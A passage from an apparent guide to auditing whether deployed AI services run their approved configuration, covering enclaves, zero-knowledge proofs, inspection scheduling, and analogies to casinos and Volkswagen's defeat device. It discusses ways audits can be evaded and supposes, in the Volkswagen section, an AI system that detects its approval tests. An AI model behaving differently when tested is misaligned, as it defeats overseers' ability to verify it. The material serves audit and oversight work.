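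Nobody has yet built the complete traffic-hashing device. The data centre would also need physical monitoring, because the device can't record data that leaves by another route.

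## Having the hardware or a cryptographic proof vouch for the model

An auditor who re-runs requests needs a copy of the weights and has to trust the provider's log. Two other methods can avoid both requirements. With hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software loaded on it. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider proves mathematically that an answer came from particular weights, without revealing them.

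### How hardware attestation works

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's ordinary operating system never receives, so the company's administrators can't read or alter what runs there. Newer chips can protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and programs.

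Suppose the parcel company runs its assistant in an enclave. The auditor's check has four steps:

1. As the enclave starts, the chip measures the software, which means that it hashes each component before running it.
2. The auditor sends the enclave a random number.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for the random number, and compares the measurements with the approved baseline.

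The random number shows that the statement is fresh, as Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains. Without it, the company could save a statement from the day of approval and present it again every month.

The chip typically keeps the measurements in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each new measurement changes the register like this:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

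If a modified program loads at any point, the final value is different. No later program can restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protected boundary has to include these too. NVIDIA calls its version Confidential Computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a set-up that encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs themselves. The auditor receives two signed statements, one from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU.

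The GPU check covers the chip and its driver, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. The same page lists a fault that can make a GPU report a mismatched measurement until someone fully stops and restarts the virtual machine. An auditor should therefore repeat a failed check before reporting a mismatch.

### Measuring the weights

The chip measures the software that loads at startup, which usually doesn't include the weights. Schnabl and colleagues found that their enclave could need memory several times the size of its startup image, so they transferred the weights in after startup. A statement covering only the startup software would be the same whether the enclave held the approved model or another one.

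The startup software therefore has to measure the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate paper with nearly the same name, describes how to do this when a company has secret weights and open-source serving software. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the evidence that the chip signs. The auditor can trust the hash because the server's code is public and the chip has confirmed that the server is running it. Hashing the loaded weights closes the gap left by checking files on disk.

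The auditor should read the code to see what the server hashes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup, including those of an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the main model). A server that hashed only the main file would miss the adapter. The startup hash also misses any quantisation done afterwards, but the instructions for that must be in the measured software, where an auditor can find them.

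If the baseline allows a quantised copy, an enclave can make it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave takes the original weights, quantises them, and publishes a signed statement containing the hashes of both sets of weights. An auditor can then accept the second hash as belonging to a version of the approved model without seeing either set. The statement shows where the copy came from but not how well it performs, so the company still has to run any tests that the approval requires.

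### Tying a user's request to the measured machine

A valid statement from one machine is no evidence about any other, so a company could keep a few approved machines for audits and use others to serve the public.

Encryption can prevent this. When the enclave starts, it generates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside, and the public key goes into the signed statement. The user's device checks the statement and then encrypts the request with the public key. Only that enclave can decrypt the request, so an unapproved machine or a server missing from the company's inventory could not read it, even if a router sent it there.

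The enclave can also sign a record of each answer. In *Trusted Model Environment*, the record links the model, the system prompt, the inputs and the output. Schnabl and colleagues also include the model's safety audit score. A user could show the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something, and the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court to prove that the audited model was driving.

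### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built much of this into a consumer product, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for iPhones and other Apple devices. In its 2024 description of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the measurements of all code on the servers in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. It also promises to publish each software image within 90 days so researchers can inspect it. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Administrators can't log in to the servers remotely, and the servers can't load unapproved code while running.

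The log would be very useful to a configuration auditor. It would have to include even a version that ran for only a few hours, because users' devices would not have sent any data to an unlogged version.

But a device accepts any Apple release listed in the log, whether or not an outsider has tested it. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated the problem on a small imitation of the service. They ran two servers with different software, both listed in the log, and had each process 27 photographs. Both servers passed the same checks and returned identical files, but one also kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version almost perfectly. Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this. The two programs had different measurements, so an auditor who required the exact measurement in the approved baseline would have told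 them apart.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, studied the real service from outside. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but Apple has released only part of the source code, and researchers can't compile it into the same files Apple ships. The servers also appeared to skip a check that is in the published code, so anyone relying on that code would have been wrong about what the servers did.

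In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that Apple will publish the software in the same way, but notes that the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own data centres continue to run in parallel. Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. For its first release, Google had an outside auditor validate the design, and it planned to let outsiders verify more later.

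### Running the safety tests inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues also use enclaves for the original approval. Auditors want to keep their test questions secret so that a company can't prepare its model for them, and the company wants to keep its weights secret. Both send their encrypted material to an enclave, which runs the tests. The enclave publishes the result in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

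When the company later deploys the model, another enclave compares the weights it receives with the hash in the log and stops if they differ. A company using this system couldn't deploy the wrong version by accident.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU, and produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave. A 16-bit version on a GPU produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and running without a GPU multiplied it by about 22.

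### Slowdowns on current chips

GPUs with built-in protection have greatly reduced the method's computing overhead. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H100 chip in 2025. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200 in 2026. The table shows how much throughput fell with the protection on.

| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One H100, 8-billion-weight model, one request at a time | 15% |
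| The same, 64 requests at a time | 3% |
| One B200, standard software settings | 35–39% |
| One B200, adjusted software | under 1% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-weight model | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, the same model | about 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypted communication, which adds at least 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to the GPU. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per token step, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions reduced this to 1.04 times. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection is on, so companies also have to plan for peak load.

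Turning the protection on may also change the system's rounding, because it blocks a fast method of sharing data among GPUs and some software then switches to another. If the protection will be on in deployment, the company should therefore run its approval tests with it on and record this in the baseline. The protection also disables detailed GPU profiling, which could make it harder to trace a fault like the one in Anthropic's token-picking code.

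### Who could fake a signed statement

Anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys can sign a statement that a machine is running software it isn't running. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Private Cloud Compute gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns these keys. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so the signed statement still comes from the company being audited.

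The version on Google Cloud is an improvement because Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so a false statement would take failures or dishonesty at both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makes of chip and letting each party choose which to trust. But one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights and test questions, so each additional make increases the risk of a leak.

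Enclaves are also vulnerable to attackers with physical access. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks, including one from 2025 based on memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory. Other attacks use side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing or power use. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could forge statements about software that the chip had never run. This is a serious concern in a configuration audit because the audited company often keeps the machines in its own building. Asad and Grunseid's speed tests don't address this risk because they assumed the hardware was secure.

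The signed statement identifies the firmware version, so an auditor can reject versions with known weaknesses. A machine that passed in March may therefore fail in April without having changed. As a physical precaution, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors the inspections when servers arrive at the data centre. On Google Cloud, Apple does not rely solely on the chips' protection against side-channel attacks.

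### Closed software and settings fetched later

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the serving software is closed-source, the auditor can confirm only that it is the same program that was approved. That is most of what a configuration audit needs, but it isn't enough to verify the weights, because the software could report the approved hash while running a different model. The auditor should at least read the code that loads and hashes the weights, and confirm that compiling it produces the program with the approved measurement.

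How much outsiders can inspect varies by supplier. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that Intel's module for protecting virtual machines is open source and has reproducible builds, so anyone can compile the code and get an identical file. Apple and Google jointly developed the host software for Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, and Google Cloud describes it as open source.

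A measured program can also fetch settings after it starts, such as a refund limit or a system prompt, and changing them doesn't change the measurement. Even Apple's design has such settings. Its security guide includes a chapter on settings and files that can change how a server behaves while running, according to the contents list captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents.

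The company can deal with this in two ways. The stricter way is to build the settings into the measured software, so that every change needs a new release with a new measurement. This suits filters and refund limits. For material that changes daily, such as the help pages, the server can hash what it fetches and include the hash in the signed record of each answer. The auditor can then check the hash against the stored copy for that day.

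### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. For an input *x* and an output *y*, it then proves this statement:

There are weights *W* such that commit(*W*) = *c* and model(*W*, *x*) = *y*

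The auditor sees the commitment *c*, the input and the output, but not the weights *W*. If the company had used different weights, it could produce a valid proof only with negligible probability.

*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer, the repeated unit of calculation in a language model. The company runs the model as usual and publishes a hash of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next. It then proves, for each layer separately, that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. The company can produce these proofs at the same time on different machines. The auditor checks them and compares the commitment to the weights with the one announced for the model.

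Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third, *C*, where each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Redoing this in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The auditor can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. This takes about 50 million multiplications, and if any entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use related checks, designed so that the auditor doesn't see the tables.

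A company that won't show its model to anyone can still prove that a customer's answer came from the same weights the testers used, and the auditor needs neither a reference copy nor a trusted chip. But the commitment has to be tied to the approved model. Otherwise the company could commit to a different model and give a valid proof that it was using that one. The testing laboratory could prevent this by computing the commitment from the weights on the day of approval, or by requiring a proof with each test answer.

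A proof covers only the calculation described in the statement it proves. The input has to include the system prompt, and the auditor still has to compare that prompt with the baseline. To cover the choice of tokens, the statement has to include the sampling rule and the seed. Filters, tools and routing need their own proofs or checks.

Proof systems generally calculate with whole numbers, so the company has to convert the model first. The proof then covers a quantised version of the original. The baseline should either name this version or set a tolerance for it.

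### How long the proofs take

zkLLM, an early system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The table shows two sets of results from autumn 2026.

| Source | Model | Text length | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
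| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small (0.12 billion weights) | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Medium (0.35 billion) | 16 tokens | 222 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large (0.77 billion) | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 billion weights | 512 tokens | 15.7 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Four models of 1 to 2 billion | 512 tokens | 41–59 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 130.6 s |

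The two sets aren't directly comparable. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used ordinary processors with 32 threads. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for proving how a company trained a model, and its times cover only the operations it proves. In the models of 1 to 2 billion weights, softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions, took more than half the time. Proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times as large.

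Cai and colleagues' unprotected H100 produced 117 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model, so it would take about 4.4 seconds to generate 512 tokens. The proof for the 13-billion-weight model took about 30 times as long. Re-running a finished answer is faster than generating it, so the proof takes very roughly 100 times as long as a re-run. These ratios are only a guide because the models and equipment differ.

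Proving every answer would take far too much computation for a busy service, but an auditor needs proofs for only a random sample. If the provider commits to its log before the sample is drawn, 300 answers are usually enough to detect that a different model produced 1% of the logged answers. At 130.6 seconds each, those proofs would take about 11 hours for a 13-billion-weight model. That is practical for a yearly audit, though leading commercial models are much larger.

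*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers of an inference with a tree of hashes, so it can later reveal a few of them and show that they were in the original set. The auditor picks a path through the model and checks only the calculations along it. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. But the 3.4 MB proof reveals the weights on that path, and a provider that altered only a few calculations might escape a single check.

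### Comparing the two methods

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The approved software is loaded, and so are the approved weights if that software hashes them | The output follows from the committed weights and the stated input |
| What the auditor must trust | The chip maker, the machine's physical security, and the code that hashes the weights | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |
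| Cost | 1–3% slower if well configured, up to 39% if not | About 30 times as long as generating the answer, for 13 billion weights |
| Secrecy | Hides weights and requests from the machine's operator; the auditor should see the serving code | Hides the weights from the auditor, who normally sees the input and output |
| Readiness | In commercial use, including on models with hundreds of billions of weights | Research systems, tested up to 13 billion weights |

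Of the two methods, only hardware attestation is practical today for every request to a large service. Its main weakness is that a compromised chip can produce a valid signature, and the auditor can't detect this by requesting another signature from the same chip. Zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of answers would be an independent check, at least for smaller models. For larger models, the auditor could instead re-run a sample on a reference copy.

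## Deciding when to check: scheduled, unannounced and continuous inspection

An inspection of a live service, however thorough, covers only the time when the auditor is looking. The unapproved Grok prompt was live for a few hours, and the Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning lasted 15 days. An auditor who tested either service a month later would have found nothing wrong.

### The chance of inspecting on the right day

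Suppose a company runs an unapproved system for 30 days in a year, and an auditor makes one-day inspections on randomly chosen days. Each inspection has a 30/365 chance, about 8.2%, of falling within those 30 days. The probability that at least one of *n* inspections does is:

1 − (1 − 30/365)ⁿ

This gives a 29% chance of catching the departure with four inspections a year and a 64% chance with twelve. Four is realistic, since AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, calls for quarterly retesting. The auditor would need 35 inspections to reach 95%. If the departure lasts only one day, twelve inspections have a 3% chance of catching it.

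These figures hold only if an inspection on the right day always finds the problem. If the auditor relies on a query test that finds it half the time (50% power), the chance of detection with twelve inspections falls from 64% to 40%.

Evenly spaced inspections are better than randomly timed ones at catching accidental faults, because random dates can leave long gaps. Twelve evenly spaced inspections a year are about 30.4 days apart, so a fault that lasts 30 days will almost always overlap one of them. But a company that knows the dates can run the approved system on those twelve days and a different system on the other 353.

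The auditor could also pick one random day in each month. This limits the gaps between visits, but once the auditor has come, say on 1 June, the company knows that nobody will come again until July. The table shows the chance of catching a 30-day departure under each schedule.

| Schedule | Accident, 4 inspections | Accident, 12 inspections | Deliberate, 12 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, announced | 33% | 99% | 0% |
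| One random day per quarter or month | 32% | 83% | As low as 3% |
| Fully random days | 29% | 64% | 64% |

The last figure holds only if the company can't work out how many inspections are left. If it knows there will be twelve and the twelfth comes in October, it can run an unapproved system undetected until the new year. The auditor can prevent this by deciding at random each morning whether to inspect, with a 1-in-30 chance of an inspection that day. It also makes sense to combine announced and random inspections. Twelve announced monthly inspections plus four random ones would catch 99% of accidental 30-day faults and 29% of deliberate departures of that length.

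An unannounced inspection also has to be fast. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, but a company can restore an old system prompt in minutes. An auditor who has to wait an hour at reception may therefore be too late. Queries from ordinary accounts avoid this problem because the company doesn't know an inspection is under way.

### Inspecting days that have already passed

An auditor of an AI service can also check its past behavior, which is much harder to do with most physical products. If the company sends the auditor a hash of its request log every night, the auditor can later re-run requests from any of those days. If the company ran an unapproved system for 30 days of a year and the auditor re-runs one request from each day, 30 of the 365 re-runs will come from that period.

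The auditor can do all of this in a single visit if the log is complete and the requests still exist. Because the parcel assistant's requests are deleted after 90 days, the auditor would have to visit at least once a quarter.

However, looking back doesn't help the users who have already received the wrong answers. If a fault continues until somebody finds it, evenly spaced monthly inspections will find it after about 15 days on average, random inspections with a 1-in-30 chance each day after about 30 days, and a daily automatic check after half a day.

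### Voting machines

Outside inspections of American voting machines are occasional and usually announced, but they can be quite informative because the machines rarely change. The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies voting systems. An accredited laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code and compiles it under controlled conditions, a process the commission calls a trusted build. Officials can compare hashes of the software on machines in use with the hashes from this build.

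Cochise County, Arizona, checked its voting equipment by comparing software hashes on 29 and 30 September 2025, about five weeks before an election. County staff copied the software from the machines onto USB drives and computed the hashes on a separate laptop while federal staff watched (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report*, 2026). They checked the election management computer, all 23 polling-place scanners, four central scanners and seven randomly selected ballot-marking devices, and every hash matched. A review of two servers in Benton County in July 2025 also found no discrepancies (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2026).

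The Cochise result is weaker evidence against deliberate tampering than against mistakes. The county had invited the inspectors and the vendor had trained its staff beforehand, so a dishonest insider would have had time to restore the approved software. The staff also followed the vendor's procedure, and the vendor's script had once reported a match without any trusted hashes. WhoWhatWhy reports that the commission investigated the vendor's installation and checking methods about 40 days before the 2020 election, over concerns involving up to 19 states.

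The inspectors also examined the safeguards that protect the machines between inspections: tamper-evident seals, electronic locks, cameras, and a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone handles critical equipment. Most of the equipment was running a version certified in November 2022, so the expected hashes had not changed for almost three years. If a machine is kept locked away, its seals are intact and its hashes match today, they probably matched last month too. The commission still recommended regular checks on a sample of machines, including before and after elections and after upgrades.

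The staff of an AI service may change it several times a week while people are using it. Confirming that the approved system is running today is therefore poor evidence that it was running last month, unless the logs cover the time in between.

### Checks that an event sets off

Casino regulators have the same problem with far more machines. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a company that tests gambling equipment, computes a hash-like signature from the approved software. An inspector can compare it with the signature of the software in a machine on the casino floor. The Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads* describes a similar procedure in which the regulator takes the signatures itself when it approves the software. But GLI acknowledges in *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023) that these comparisons can be cumbersome and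 slow, especially when an inspector has many machines to check.

Regulators also require gaming machines to check themselves. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a machine must check its programs whenever the power comes back on, the game resets or someone opens the door. If a program is invalid, the machine must not run it. These triggers are sensible because anyone replacing the software will probably have to open the door or restart the machine.

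Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, by contrast, the regulator's staff inspect slot machines and certain other equipment on site before first use and after any modification. This works for changes the regulator knows about, but it can miss secret modifications because whoever makes them is unlikely to ask for an inspection.

Reviews triggered by an AI company's releases miss changes the company makes secretly. They are still worthwhile because new faults are most likely to appear in a release, and the auditor can repeat the approval tests before most users get the new version. To catch secret changes, the system itself has to trigger the review. A server can hash the weights each time it loads them, and a settings database can notify the auditor each time somebody edits the system prompt or the refund limit.

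An incident or a surge in complaints should also trigger a review. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 would have been a good reason to inspect the whole product, but by then users had already been affected.

### Automatic checks every day

Some casino games run on a central server, which makes them more like an AI service. Nevada requires these systems to be able to check their programs at least once every 24 hours and on request. The system keeps the results for at least 90 days. It also logs every addition, removal or alteration of a program on the server, with the time, the person responsible and the reason.

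GLI's draft standard for online gambling, GLI (2026), has the same 24-hour limit and requires the check to include program files, configurations, and any database elements that directly affect the system's operation. An AI company could easily overlook the database elements, which may include its system prompt. The draft also requires a way for a third party to verify the software independently of any process within the system.

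A daily check can miss a short departure from the approved system. If someone changes a prompt for four hours, a check at a random time each day has a one-in-six chance of catching it. If the check always runs at 3 a.m., anyone who knows this can avoid it. Hourly checks would catch the four-hour change, and so would a tamper-proof log of every edit.

Statistical tests of a system's answers sometimes raise false alarms by chance, but hash checks almost never do. If a company tested each of 10,000 servers daily at a 1% false alarm rate, it would get about 100 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

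Nevada has a rule for monitoring machines whose games involve skill. After every 10,000 games, the machine compares the share of bets it has paid back with the share it should pay back in theory. If the two differ by more than 4% three times in a row, the machine stops. Requiring three results in a row greatly reduces false alarms. If chance alone pushed one result in 20 over the limit, and the results were independent, three in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 tries. But a faulty machine may run for 30,000 games before it stops.

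### The inspector who rigged slot machines

In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris was one of only five people who reviewed electronic games for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. The board's agents used laptops to check that slot machines worked correctly, and Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* explains that connecting a laptop to a machine installed the cheating program. The machine would then pay a jackpot when someone bet a particular sequence of coins.

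More frequent inspections would have made things worse, because each one could infect another machine. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots, but nobody knew the real total.

Harris was caught because of a different scheme. In January 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at keno, a lottery-style game, in Atlantic City, after Harris used the game's confidential source code to predict the numbers. The casino became suspicious because the accomplice wanted cash and had no identification. The Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology* dates Harris's arrest for the slot machine fraud to that December. He was sentenced to seven years in prison, and the board changed its internal controls.

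An AI auditor's monitoring software could do far more damage than Harris's laptops if it ran on 10,000 servers and could change files. It should have read-only access to files. Someone other than its author should review each version, and the baseline should include that version's hash. Nevada now requires at least two people to be present for anyone to get administrator access to a server-based game, and an audit firm could apply the same rule to its own tools.

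### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests for years because their software could detect when they were being tested. More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016.

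The first strong evidence came from a small study that wasn't looking for fraud. The ICCT, a research organisation, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. In the study, Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

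On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had emitted about half the limit or less in the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. The third car generally met the limit but emitted about ten times the limit on the hilly route, so a high reading on the road did not by itself prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

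The tests took place in spring 2013 and the report came out in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to cheating until 3 September 2015, almost 16 months later (Thiruvengadam, 2019). According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the study led state and federal regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating after they demanded an explanation. Later in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add screening for cheating software to its checks.

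The cheating software was already in these cars when the regulator approved them, so an audit that compared their software hashes with the approved version could have passed every one. An AI system that detected its approval tests would cause the same problem. The auditor therefore also needs evidence from ordinary use, such as re-runs of real users' requests. As with the cars, a surprising result would justify an investigation but would not by itself prove cheating.

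### Findings that lapse

An auditor's report may stay on a company's website long after the system has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system, and define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. Alternatively, the finding could have an expiry date.

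For the parcel assistant, an auditor might report on 1 March that the deployed system matched the baseline. The finding remains current while these conditions hold:

- The hashes of the weights and filters stay the same.
- The refund limit is no higher than €50.
- Every request goes to a server on the company's list.
- The date is no later than 31 May.

If a manager raises the refund limit to €500 on 20 March, the finding lapses that day. The system did match on 1 March, but customers can no longer rely on the report to describe the current system.

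If the auditor depends on the company to report that a condition has failed, the finding could remain in force after an unreported failure. Where possible, the conditions should therefore be ones that software can check automatically. The expiry date limits the damage from failures the software misses.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different parts of a company at different intervals. Things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, would get a thorough assessment once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts, including settings and the API's behaviour.

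There are precedents in information security and aviation, where certified organisations must keep meeting the requirements or have their certificates amended. But AI systems may change much more often, and the effects of a change may be subtle or appear gradually. There is also no agreement yet on how large a change should require recertification.

The threshold strongly affects how often a finding lapses. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes a year and 1% of them are large enough to end the finding. It would then lapse 20 times a year, or about every 18 days. If each review took two weeks, the company could be without a current finding for up to 280 days a year. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, which would let auditors finish the review before the release. With a much higher threshold, the finding would lapse less often, but users might be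 relying on a report about a noticeably different system.

### Applying this to a service that changes every week

Daily self-checks suit AI services because each server can hash its weights in minutes, but the list of approved hashes is harder to manage. During a gradual release, some servers run the old version and others the new one, so the list must include both hashes. The company should remove the old hash once the release is complete. Otherwise, a server running last year's version will still pass.

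Online gambling companies also update their software often, so some regulators approve the process for making changes. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Sports Wagering Platform Change Management Program* requires a betting company to submit its procedure for deciding how critical each update is and which updates must go to an independent laboratory. The regulator may also require a full certification every year. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Industry Guidance 2024-01* (2024) combines annual recertification with a quarterly audit log of changes. A similar arrangement for AI would let small updates go ahead immediately, and the yearly test would show whether they had added up to a larger change.

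Nevada's rule that an invalid program must not run would need some adaptation for AI servers. If one server out of 10,000 fails its check, the company can stop sending it requests and hardly anyone will notice. If all 10,000 fail at once, the most likely cause is a mistake in the list of hashes, and shutting them all down could do more harm than leaving them on while someone investigates. Nevada also forbids server-based systems from making changes that would affect a game in progress. An AI company could likewise keep each conversation on the version it started with, making it easier to establish later which version gave a particular answer.

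File checks are less informative for AI than for gambling, because they miss faults like Anthropic's token-picking bug. The company therefore also needs something like Nevada's payback check.

Suppose 3% of the parcel assistant's conversations ended in a refund during the approval tests. The company could calculate this share for each batch of 10,000 conversations and alert the auditor if it rose above 3.5%, which would happen by chance in only about one batch in 500. But a strike at the depot would also lead to more refunds, even if the assistant hadn't changed. A casino knows the theoretical payback of its games in advance, but the company can't know the right number of refunds in advance because it depends on what happens to the parcels. The auditor would have to re-run some of the conversations on the reference copy to find out whether the assistant or the parcel service had changed.

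## Weighing the evidence and writing the auditor's opinion

No single check covers everything, so an auditor has to combine several and decide what the combined results support. Suppose the parcel company publishes a statement that every customer who used its assistant from 1 July to 30 September got the approved version. The company operates in four countries, and a regulator and several large online shops rely on the statement. The company hires an auditor for an assurance engagement, in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion on another party's claim.

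### Which method supports which claim

The company's statement is true only if the approved weights were on the servers, the servers ran them, and the rest of the configuration matched, for all users and the whole period. The table shows which methods support each of these claims and what the auditor has to assume.

| Method | Right weights stored | Right weights running | Right configuration | For all users | For the whole period | Assumption |
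|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing files | Yes | No | Files only | Only on servers checked | Only on days checked | The approved hashes are genuine and the hashing tool works |
| Reading change records | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | The records are complete and nobody has altered them |
| Sending queries | No | Catches another model, but rarely an 8-bit copy | Partly | Only on routes tested | Only on days tested | The service doesn't recognise the test |
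| Re-running logged requests | No | Yes | Logged prompts and settings | Yes | Yes | The log is complete and the reference copy is right |
| Hardware attestation | No | Yes, if the software hashes the loaded weights | Measured parts only | Yes, if only measured machines can read requests | Yes, if the company keeps every signed statement | The chip and its signing keys are secure |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | Yes | Only what the proof covers | Yes, for a random sample of the log | Yes, for a random sample of the log | The log is complete and the company committed to the approved weights |

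The parcel company has no hardware attestation on its servers and no system for producing proofs. The evidence about which weights ran for all users over three months therefore comes mostly from re-running logged requests. Even a perfect set of hashes can't make up for an incomplete log, so the auditor has to test the log itself.

Two methods provide less additional evidence when they depend on the same assumption. For example, the request log adds little support to the change register if one team can edit both. Queries from ordinary accounts are less likely to detect a change in the system, but the auditor keeps the answers, so the company can't edit them.

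### The plan

The auditor plans these tests:

- Hash the files on all 24 servers on three unannounced dates.
- Examine all 14 changes to the weights, system prompt, filters, routing and refund tool, and a random 59 of the other 600 changes.
- Send 300 requests from ordinary accounts and look for each one in the log.
- Re-run 300 random logged requests on the reference copy, 100 at the end of each month, because the company deletes conversations after 90 days.

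The auditor also decides in advance how large a mismatch must be to matter. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. Under this standard, an error is material if, alone or combined with other errors, it could reasonably influence the decisions of the people relying on the statement.

After talking to the regulator and the shops, the auditor sets a materiality threshold of 0.5% of conversations. Any increase in the refund limit or any disabled filter would be material however briefly it lasted, because it could do serious harm within a few hours.

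### What the auditor finds

All the hashes match, all 300 test requests are in the log, and the 300 re-run requests match within the tolerance. The 14 most important changes all have approvals, but two of the 59 sampled changes do not.

The hashes need no further work. They establish that the approved files were on the servers on three particular days.

The auditor needs to do more work on the two missing approvals. Two out of 59 is 3.4%, which is below the 5% the auditor was willing to tolerate, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 10.3%, or about 60 of the 600 changes. The IAASB gives a similar example, in which the criteria allow a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%. There, too, the auditor may need to do more because the result is too close to the limit.

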